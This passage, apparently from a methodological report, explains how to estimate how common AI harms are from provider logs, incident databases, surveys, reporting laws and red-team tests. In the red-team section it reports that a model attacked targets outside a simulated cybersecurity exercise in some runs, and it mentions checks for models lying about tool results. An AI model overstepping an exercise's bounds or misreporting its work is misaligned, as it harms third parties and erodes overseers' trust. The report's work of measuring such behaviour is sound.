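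To estimate the share of users affected, the company should sample accounts and label everything each account did that week. If it samples conversations instead, a user with fifty conversations is fifty times as likely to enter the sample as a user with one.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged conversations are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

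flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.20%. If sensitivity is 80%, the answer depends on specificity as follows.

| Specificity | False alarms per million non-cases | True rate | Cases among 100 million conversations |
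|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.250% | 250,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.125% | 125,000 |
| 99.85% | 1,500 | 0.063% | 63,000 |
| 99.8% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier with a specificity of 99.8% would produce all 2,000 flags in a sample of a million conversations that contained no suicidal users. When a harm is rare, nearly every conversation is an opportunity for a false alarm, so even a tiny error rate can produce false alarms that far outnumber the real cases. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 99.9%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate from 0.125% to 0.167%. If the formula gives a negative number, as it would with a specificity of 99.7%, the classifier must be making fewer false alarms on this traffic than the company thought.

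Reviewers must read many conversations to measure specificity precisely enough. If they check *n* harmless conversations and find no false alarms, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Telling a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.85% is even harder. In 10,000 harmless conversations, the first would produce about 10 false alarms and the second about 15, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

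Reviewers can avoid most of this work by reading the flagged conversations instead. Suppose they check a random 400 of the 2,000 and find that half are real cases. Then about 0.10% of all conversations are real cases that the classifier caught. Dividing by the classifier's 80% sensitivity gives an estimated overall rate of 0.125%, with a margin of error of only about 0.01 percentage points from the hand check.

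The cases the classifier missed make up about one in 4,000 of the unflagged conversations in this example, so a reviewer would have to read thousands to find one. Testing the classifier's sensitivity on known cases is much easier. But people usually find those cases because the signs are obvious, so the test will probably overstate sensitivity, and the company will then underestimate the true rate. Reading conversations is also slow and unpleasant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

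False alarms also distort trends, because a constant false-alarm rate, unlike a constant reporting bias, does not cancel out when an analyst compares two years. Suppose the true rate halves from 0.125% to 0.0625%, while sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 99.9%. The flagged rate falls only from 0.20% to 0.15%, so a company that tracked it would report a 25% improvement when the real improvement was 50%. The company would also understate the increase if the harm doubled.

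### OpenAI's figures

In an October 2025 statement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations involving suicidal planning and 0.07% had conversations involving psychosis or mania. It first wrote detailed guides defining each kind of sensitive conversation and asked outside mental health experts to review them, then estimated how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. The statement gives no sample size, margin of error, sensitivity or specificity, and no indication of whether OpenAI corrected the percentages for false alarms.

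OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote. The company says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The effect on the suicide figure could be large. Suppose that 0.15% is the share of users the classifier flagged, with no correction for its errors, and that it catches 80% of the users it should. With no false alarms, the true share would be 0.19%, or 1.5 million people among 800 million weekly users. If the classifier also wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the true share would be 0.06%, or about 500,000 people. These error rates are hypothetical, but without the real ones an outsider can't rule out either answer.

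Weekly user rates are especially vulnerable to false alarms, because each user sends many messages and one false alarm may be enough to flag the user. At 18 billion messages a week, 800 million users send an average of about 22 each. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, and the false alarms fell on different people, it would wrongly flag about 0.22% of users, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimate. The share would be lower if false alarms cluster, as they probably do, since a novelist working on a story about suicide may trigger dozens. It would also be lower if OpenAI requires stronger evidence than one message before counting a user.

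OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates. It warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. The categories also overlap, so adding the 0.15% for emotional attachment to the other two figures would count some people twice. The share with at least one of the three signs could be from 0.15% to 0.37%.

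Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were desirable agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. They were judging the replies, not the users' state of mind, so their rate of disagreement isn't an error rate for the 0.15%. It suggests that hand-checked labels for the chatbot's behaviour are uncertain, and any correction that treats them as the truth will look more exact than it is.

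In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new prevalence figure. In April, STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) still relied on the October figures and noted that most of the numbers date from when people typed to chatbots instead of speaking to them.

In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenage users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Researchers could use these figures for exposure in a denominator, but they can learn little about the heaviest users from an average. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within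 five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Many chats would have ended in those five minutes anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these chats with similar ones without a reminder.

### Anthropic's figures

Sharma and colleagues give much more detail about their study of Claude, so we can see where errors could arise. They drew their 1.5 million conversations at random from one week of December traffic on Anthropic's consumer service. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and four covered circumstances that might add to the danger, such as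 the user's vulnerability.

| Finding | Share of conversations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 | – |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | About 0.072–0.080% |
| Signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% | 0.045–0.052% |
| Signs that actions had been distorted, such as regret over a message Claude drafted | 0.018% | 0.016–0.021% |
| Signs that value judgments had been distorted | None found | – |

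Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

The ranges are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for sampling error. To test the larger model, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model applied the scales correctly, but it can't establish a rate as low as 0.076%.

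That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first screening. If the larger model wrongly rated just 0.5% of the screened conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. A reviewer checking 50 conversations would be unlikely to see one such mistake. Agreement within one level is also weak evidence against such errors, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. The study reports 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, so most of them were moderate. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

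The hand-checked conversations also came from a different population than the random sample. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's staff did not read the randomly sampled conversations, so the researchers tested their classifiers on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screening model kept about 22% of a sample of these rated conversations but only 7% of ordinary traffic. A classifier's error rates can change when the mix of conversations changes this much, just as estimates of age from skeletons go wrong when the reference collection has a different mix of ages from the population being studied.

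Screening loses some real cases but also reduces false alarms. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those with at least one moderate or severe rating. If it lost severe cases at the same rate, the 0.076% would rise to about 0.086%, though Sharma and colleagues found that it lost fewer of the serious ones. Screening also removes more than nine tenths of the conversations that could produce false alarms. If 0.5% of the remaining conversations were wrongly flagged, they would make up only 0.04% of all conversations. The published tests do not settle whether missed cases lower the estimate more than false alarms raise it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

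The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If Claude attracted more programmers, the overall rate would fall even if people seeking relationship advice were no safer.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But users chose whether to rate, and the rise may reflect more vulnerable people giving ratings or people becoming more willing to confide in Claude. The random sample from December 2025 doesn't depend on users choosing to rate, but it covers only one week, so it can't show a trend.

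### What the logs leave out

Random sampling removes selection bias only within the set of conversations the company draws from. Williams and colleagues' rates don't cover OpenAI's business service, its coding tool Codex, its employees' chats, or the API, which other companies use to build ChatGPT's models into their own products. The rates also exclude Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

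These exclusions could bias a harm rate in either direction. Coding sessions probably involve few suicidal users, so leaving them out raises the measured rate. Someone with a painful secret may prefer a Temporary Chat, in which case leaving out Temporary Chats lowers it. An analyst who doesn't know the rate in the missing traffic can test a range of possible rates. Suppose the sample covers 70% of conversations and has a harm rate of 0.10%. If the rate in the other 30% is half as high, the overall rate is 0.085%. If it is five times as high, the overall rate is 0.22%.

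Sharma and colleagues covered only Anthropic's consumer service and screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Companies describe some of those users in separate threat reports, usually after banning their accounts. Sharma and colleagues expect rates of distortion to differ substantially between companies, because the companies' models behave differently and attract different people. A low rate for Claude is therefore weak evidence that the rate is also low for a chatbot designed as a romantic companion.

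No company's logs cover models that people download and run on their own computers, which can make a safety measure look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 users a week receive harmful replies from a chatbot, and the company blocks all such replies. If 400 of those users switch to a downloaded model that gives the same replies, the company's logs will show a fall from 1,000 to zero, even though 400 users a week still receive harmful replies.

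Even stored conversations can be misleading when read one at a time. A user may mention a recent bereavement on Monday, ask about medicines on Wednesday and say goodbye to a pet on Friday, without any single conversation looking dangerous. Sharma and colleagues could not follow people from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates intended to recognise risk that emerges over time. Better detection would raise the measured rate even if users were no more distressed.

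The largest gap in provider logs is what happens after the conversation, since few users come back to describe it. Most users who showed signs of distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret, and users gave such conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them can't report it, so finding no distorted value judgments among 1.5 million conversations is poor evidence that there were none.

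### The company's interest and outside audit

The companies that hold the logs have a stake in the results. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding and that lawyers intended to file more. In June, the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several American states had subpoenaed the company over user safety while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A low estimate of harm would help OpenAI in court and with investors.

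A company can get a lower figure without falsifying anything. Suppose the true rate is 0.125% of conversations. A cautious classifier with 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity would flag 0.07% of them, while a more aggressive one with 90% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity would flag 0.31%. Both classifiers are defensible for different purposes, so a company that published the flagged rate without correcting it could choose between two figures that differ by a factor of four. It could also count only explicit signs of danger, report messages instead of users, or publish nothing.

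Because companies can choose not to publish figures, it is unfair to treat a published figure as a sign of a worse product. OpenAI's 0.15% figure led to headlines about more than a million suicidal users, while a rival that released no figure avoided such headlines. Companies also publish some unflattering results. Using Anthropic's own data, two Anthropic employees and two outside researchers published the finding that users tend to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs.

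Outsiders can already test a company's detection system by posing as users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes testers who discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent received an alert. If the system caught a quarter of such cases, the chance of twelve accounts in a row producing no alert would be only about 3%.

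OpenAI disputes that this was a fair test. According to 凤凰网, the company replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations eventually triggered an alert. Only OpenAI can check when the alerts became active, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The company may also have detected some of the conversations without notifying a parent, so the test is better evidence about the alerts than about the classifier behind OpenAI's prevalence figures.

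An auditor with access to the logs could settle such questions. The auditor would draw the sample, have clinicians label part of it without seeing the classifier's answers, and publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity along with the rate. The auditor could also plant realistic test conversations among the real ones to check how many cases the classifier misses. If several companies used the same definitions, their rates would be comparable for the first time, and Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions partly for this purpose. Their study also suggests that an auditor could protect privacy by running most of the analysis inside the company's systems and taking away only totals.

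Public data are a poor substitute for provider logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Predictions of newer models' misbehaviour were less accurate with WildChat than with OpenAI's recent logs. WildChat is probably worse for studying suicide, because people in crisis have good reason not to let researchers publish their conversations.

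An audit would still cover only what the company stores. To find out what happened to people afterwards, the auditor would have to ask a random sample of flagged users, with their consent. The survey would miss users who had died, and it might also miss many of those who had suffered most, because they might not want to answer.

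## Estimating from user reports and incident databases

Some harms, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, don't appear in provider logs, so researchers can count them only if someone reports them. The main public counts come from incident databases compiled from news coverage.

### From a harm to a public record

Before a harm reaches an incident database, the victim usually has to notice it, connect it to AI and complain. A journalist then has to write about it, and the database has to include the article. The share of harms that reach the database is the product of the probabilities of these steps. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how much this share can differ between two kinds of harm.

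| Step | Driverless taxi hits a pedestrian | Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notices the harm | 100% | 20% |
| Victim connects it to AI | 90% | 10% |
| Victim complains | 50% | 5% |
| Press covers it | 40% | 2% |
| Database adds it | 50% | 50% |
| Share recorded | 9% | 0.001% |

At these rates, nine entries of each kind would represent 100 collisions and 900,000 rejections.

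Users don't report some harms because no single victim can see them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses an entry about YouTube, whose recommendation system reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result. This was a difference between groups, so no viewer could have detected it from their own screen.

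User reports and incident databases often miss AI-enabled fraud because victims don't connect the harm to AI. A man who sends money to a caller with his daughter's voice may never learn that the voice was synthetic. Even if he does, he rarely knows which company's software produced it. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the AI Incident Database's cases since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that news stories about scams on Facebook implicate its owner, Meta, but don't identify the scammers' tools.

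People can also wrongly blame AI for harm. The database includes alleged harms, and many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "purportedly" because editors must rely on public information. Paeth and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to tell whether a harm would have happened without the AI system.

Victims of fraud or sexual images may keep quiet out of shame. Others complain only to the company, which has good reason to keep the complaint private because a written record of harm can become evidence against it in court (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would share their records, but says they have not. Many companies collect user complaints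 and bug reports without calling them incidents.

The press reports more on well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. But OpenAI has an enormous number of users and gets a lot of press attention, so its total is weak evidence of whether its products are more dangerous than a smaller rival's.

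### How the databases collect cases

Volunteers choose articles to submit to the AI Incident Database, and editors combine those about the same event into one numbered entry. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1,828.

The editors' own research affects which harms appear in the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Judging by their titles, 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of fake videos around an election there prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search also suggests that the database misses many incidents in other small countries, where no editor has looked as closely.

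Entries can be added years after the event. One from the same batch concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. An analyst who counted entries by the date they were added would place that arrest in 2026. Counting by the date of the event avoids this error, but recent years will always have too few entries at first.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that depends on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet) and unrelated news.

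In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Hazards account for some of the difference. Recent ones include a warning about AI from the head of MI6, the British intelligence service, and Tesla's announced goal of worldwide self-driving by 2027. An analyst counting harms has to remove such entries first.

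The monitor also counts some events more than once. It gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor will probably record later articles as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit one year and a verdict the next could produce three entries. The software compares new events with similar old ones to prevent this, but it misses some duplicates. On 4 December the OECD had two entries for what looks like a single fall in the price of bitcoin.

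Both databases rely on the news, so they also duplicate each other. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. This is Incident 1543 in the AI Incident Database, and it also appears in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026), which combines it with a separate event in which someone shot at another Waymo taxi. Adding the databases together would count the ambulance incident twice, and using only the OECD's entries would count two events as one.

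Entries also represent different amounts of harm. Two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026, two days apart, and each crash has its own entry in the AI Incident Database. A Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people also has one entry.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

Driverless cars are a rare case where a news-based record can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report its collisions within ten days and its mileage every year. The rule covers any collision that causes property damage, injury or death, according to *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of driverless car crashes. Companies face penalties if they don't comply, so the count depends much less on press interest than a news-based one does. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham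 and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless car cases in the AI Incident Database.

The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025, which the paper gives as 85 months, although those dates span only 74. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. Late press coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never raised the correlation above 0.199 or produced a statistically significant result.

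Small numbers probably explain part of the weak correlation. Suppose collisions average 10 a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the press covers a random 8% of them. The expected correlation between the two counts would be only about 0.4, even with no bias in which cases the press selected. The observed correlation is lower still, which suggests that sparse coverage isn't the only cause. Another likely cause is that the two sources cover somewhat different events. The database includes incidents outside California, incidents without a collision, and Teslas with a human driver in charge.

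Abraham and colleagues also used each source to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of the counts. The sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the improvement on chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

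A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The sources were bound to disagree in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months and the state's reports never put a month in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. In the other 39 months they agreed about 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is better than the kappa suggests but still poor.

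The database was particularly misleading in October 2023, when a taxi from the company Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian and Cruise suspended its operations. Cruise's reported collisions, which had been six to eight a month, fell to almost none, but news coverage surged and the database's measure of risk rose slightly.

According to the state's figures, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The database recorded 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat, and the rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the decline is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

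Abraham and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than greater danger. That may be right, but the rate divides a news-based count of incidents by miles driven only in California. If journalists had lost interest in minor crashes, the rate would have fallen without the cars becoming any safer.

The researchers still think the database is useful to an expert who reads the articles. The conference abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* states that such reading recovers turning points that the statistics miss. They set aside Teslas and incidents outside California and identified three changes from the remaining articles: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. They say this sequence marks two of the most important boundaries for policy, around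 the period of greatest risk.

This is weaker evidence than the statistical comparison. The experts were the researchers themselves, who also had the state's data, so nobody has shown that an independent reader would choose the same dates. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so risk depends mainly on miles driven. They acknowledge that their reading therefore identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

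Driverless car crashes should be among the easiest harms for a news-based database to track, because they happen in public and people can usually see which company is involved. A database that tracks them this badly is unlikely to do better with harms that happen in private.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

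Suppose one database has 300 cases of a harm, another has 200, and 60 cases are on both. The first database therefore contains 60 of the second's 200 cases, or 30%. If the second is a fair sample of all cases, the first contains 30% of those too, so the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. In general,

total cases = cases on first list × cases on second list / cases on both.

Together, the two databases contain 440 different cases, which leaves an estimated 560 in neither. The margin of error from chance is about 190 in either direction.

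The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. News-based databases violate this assumption, because the same article often puts a case on both lists. Suppose half of the 60 shared cases are on both lists only because they came from the same news. Independent lists of the same size would have shared 30 cases, and the estimate would be 300 × 200 / 30 = 2,000. The extra overlap halves the estimate to 1,000, an error five times as large as the margin for chance.

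Two lists can overlap too much even if neither copies the other, because both are more likely to include newsworthy harms. Suppose there are 200 dramatic cases, each with an 80% chance of entering either list, and 1,800 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. Each list will have about 250 cases, and about 132 will be on both. The formula gives roughly 470 cases when the true number is 2,000. Harms that victims never notice have no chance of entering either list, so the estimate leaves them out.

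Mistakes in matching cases between the two lists usually make the estimate too high. If an analyst failed to recognise 15 of the 60 shared cases, the overlap would appear to be 45 and the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333. Such matches are easy to miss. The two databases give the Austin ambulance case different titles, for example, and one combines it with another event. Duplicates within a list also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the second list's 200 cases were repeats, the correct estimate would be 300 × 180 / 60 = 900, not 1,000.

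If the matching is accurate, an estimate from two news-based lists is probably a minimum. A better second list would come from a source the press has little influence on, such as complaints to a regulator or hospital records. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly some of the lists depend on one another, but they still have to make an assumption about the cases missing from all of them.

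### Asking people directly

A survey of a random sample of people can count victims who never complained and whose cases no journalist covered. For example, UNICEF's estimate of at least 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in a year came from household surveys in just 11 countries. Atherton lists 12 new database entries about synthetic sexual imagery worldwide for May to July 2026. Some entries involve many victims, but no plausible correction to the database would have produced the UNICEF figure.

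Surveys miss victims who have died or are unaware of the harm, and they also collect some wrong answers. Some respondents exaggerate or misunderstand the question, and others place an event from fifteen months ago within the past year. Like a classifier's false alarms, these mistakes can outnumber the true reports when a harm is rare. If 0.5% of respondents wrongly say yes, a true prevalence of 0.1% will appear as 0.6%.

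Measuring rare harms also requires very large samples. A survey would have to reach a million people to find about 100 victims of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. Surveys are therefore better suited to common harms, such as attempted fraud, than to rare ones, such as chatbot-related suicide attempts.

A survey can also make user reports more informative by showing what share of victims complain. Suppose a company receives 500 complaints in a year about dangerous medical advice from its chatbot. It surveys a random sample of users and finds 200 who say they received such advice, four of whom complained. If 2% of victims complain, the 500 complaints represent about 25,000 victims. With only four complainants in the sample, though, the true share could be from about 0.5% to 5%, and the number of victims from about 10,000 to 90,000.

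The survey gives a direct estimate of prevalence, so the company wouldn't need complaints for that. Complaints are useful between surveys because they arrive every day. If they suddenly doubled, the company would have reason to investigate. It would first need to check whether a news story or a more prominent "report" button had made people more likely to complain.

### Mandatory reporting rules

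California's crash reports were useful for testing the database because the state makes companies report even minor collisions and researchers can access the reports. The newer laws on AI in general are much narrower. The table draws on a May 2026 account by Mengesha and colleagues.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Status | Duty to publish individual reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents" | Phased in, starting with general-purpose models | None |
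| California SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control over a model | In force | None |
| New York RAISE Act | A similar handful of developers | Similar events | From 2027 | None |

Even if regulators published every report, researchers couldn't use them to estimate how common most harms are. A case where a chatbot gave one person bad medical advice would not normally have to be reported under the California or New York law. Mengesha and colleagues say the EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

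They found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) does include China, which has required companies to report "illegal content" to the government since 2023. Whether that counts depends on how an incident is defined, since these reports can include content that harmed no one and miss harmful content that is legal.

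In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define the kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the details and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where companies and officials already regularly share information. That would be easier, but researchers would learn little about harm to ordinary users.

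Regulators also have to decide whether the reports are for learning or for enforcement. Wei and Heim note that a system meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes will receive fewer voluntary reports if the same agency can use them to impose fines. Few reporting systems in other industries are designed for both. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

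A count is much easier to correct when the reporting system captures most cases. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, 910 reports imply 1,000 collisions, and if the true coverage were only 85%, the estimate would rise only to 1,071. If an AI incident database captures somewhere between 0.5% and 2% of the cases of a harm, ten entries could represent anywhere from 500 to 2,000 cases.

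## Estimating from red-team findings

Red-teamers look for failures, often before a company releases a model, by choosing inputs they expect to cause trouble. Their success rate is the chance that the model fails on those inputs. It isn't the prevalence of failures in real use, because it doesn't account for how often users send similar inputs.

### Weighting failures by how common their contexts are

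To estimate a prevalence, an analyst can divide all requests into contexts, such as homework questions or requests for medical advice, and add up the failures from each:

harm rate = sum over all contexts of (share of requests in the context × failure rate in the context).

A "harm" here is a harmful reply, whether or not it hurts anyone.

Suppose a model fails on 40% of a red team's prompts, and prompts like these make up one in a million real requests. Such prompts would then cause 0.4 failures per million requests. The table combines this rate with the rates from two other contexts, using invented figures.

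| Context | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like the red team's | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Ambiguous requests on sensitive topics | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Everything else | Nearly all | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The total is 15.4 failures per million. If the company fixed every failure the red team found, the team's success rate would fall from 40% to zero, but the harm rate would fall by less than 3%. If the failure rate on everyday requests instead rose from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the harm rate would rise by about two thirds, and a red team that tried only hard prompts would not detect the increase. The company might still start with the failures the red team found if they were much more severe.

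The shares are usually harder to find than the failure rates. If prompts like the red team's made up one in 10,000 requests, they would add 40 failures per million instead of 0.4. A company can look for such prompts in its logs, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real users' conversations.

Williams and colleagues published both kinds of rate for the same OpenAI models. The hard prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

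| Model and type of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, self-harm | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5, violent wrongdoing | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.2, self-harm | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

For GPT-5, the hard-prompt rate was about 900 times the real rate for self-harm but about 50 times the real rate for violent wrongdoing, so no single factor converts hard-prompt rates into real ones. Changes in the hard-prompt rate don't predict changes in the real rate well either. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, self-harm failures fell by 72% on the hard prompts but by 26% in real use, and the smaller fall could be due to chance because the GPT-5.2 sample had only about ten cases.

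OpenAI also runs its hard-prompt tests without the additional safeguards used in deployment, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. This makes failures more common in the tests.

Hard prompts can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of sensitive requests, and their failures are independent. If testers keep only the requests on which the old model failed, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about 10%. The new model will appear ten times as safe, although the two are equally safe.

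If each red-team attempt has a 1% chance of success, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting the share of testers who succeed therefore gives a much higher figure than reporting the share of attempts that succeed.

The wording of the test also affects the rate. According to OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. If a tenth of real instructions for such exercises didn't mention internet access and the rest ruled it out this explicitly, the combined rate would be about 1.6%, but nobody has published the actual share.

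### Simulating a release with real conversations

Analysts don't need to list the contexts if they can draw a random sample of real requests, because each context will appear in the sample about as often as it does in real use. Williams and colleagues used this idea, which they call deployment simulation, to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They cut off conversations with an older model after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply.

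Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or shirking, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations.

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had inspected the results. The results therefore could not have influenced either set of GPT-5.4 forecasts, but the second set came too late to inform the release.

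Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts in the categories that both covered. Real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times, a difference too small to be decisive.

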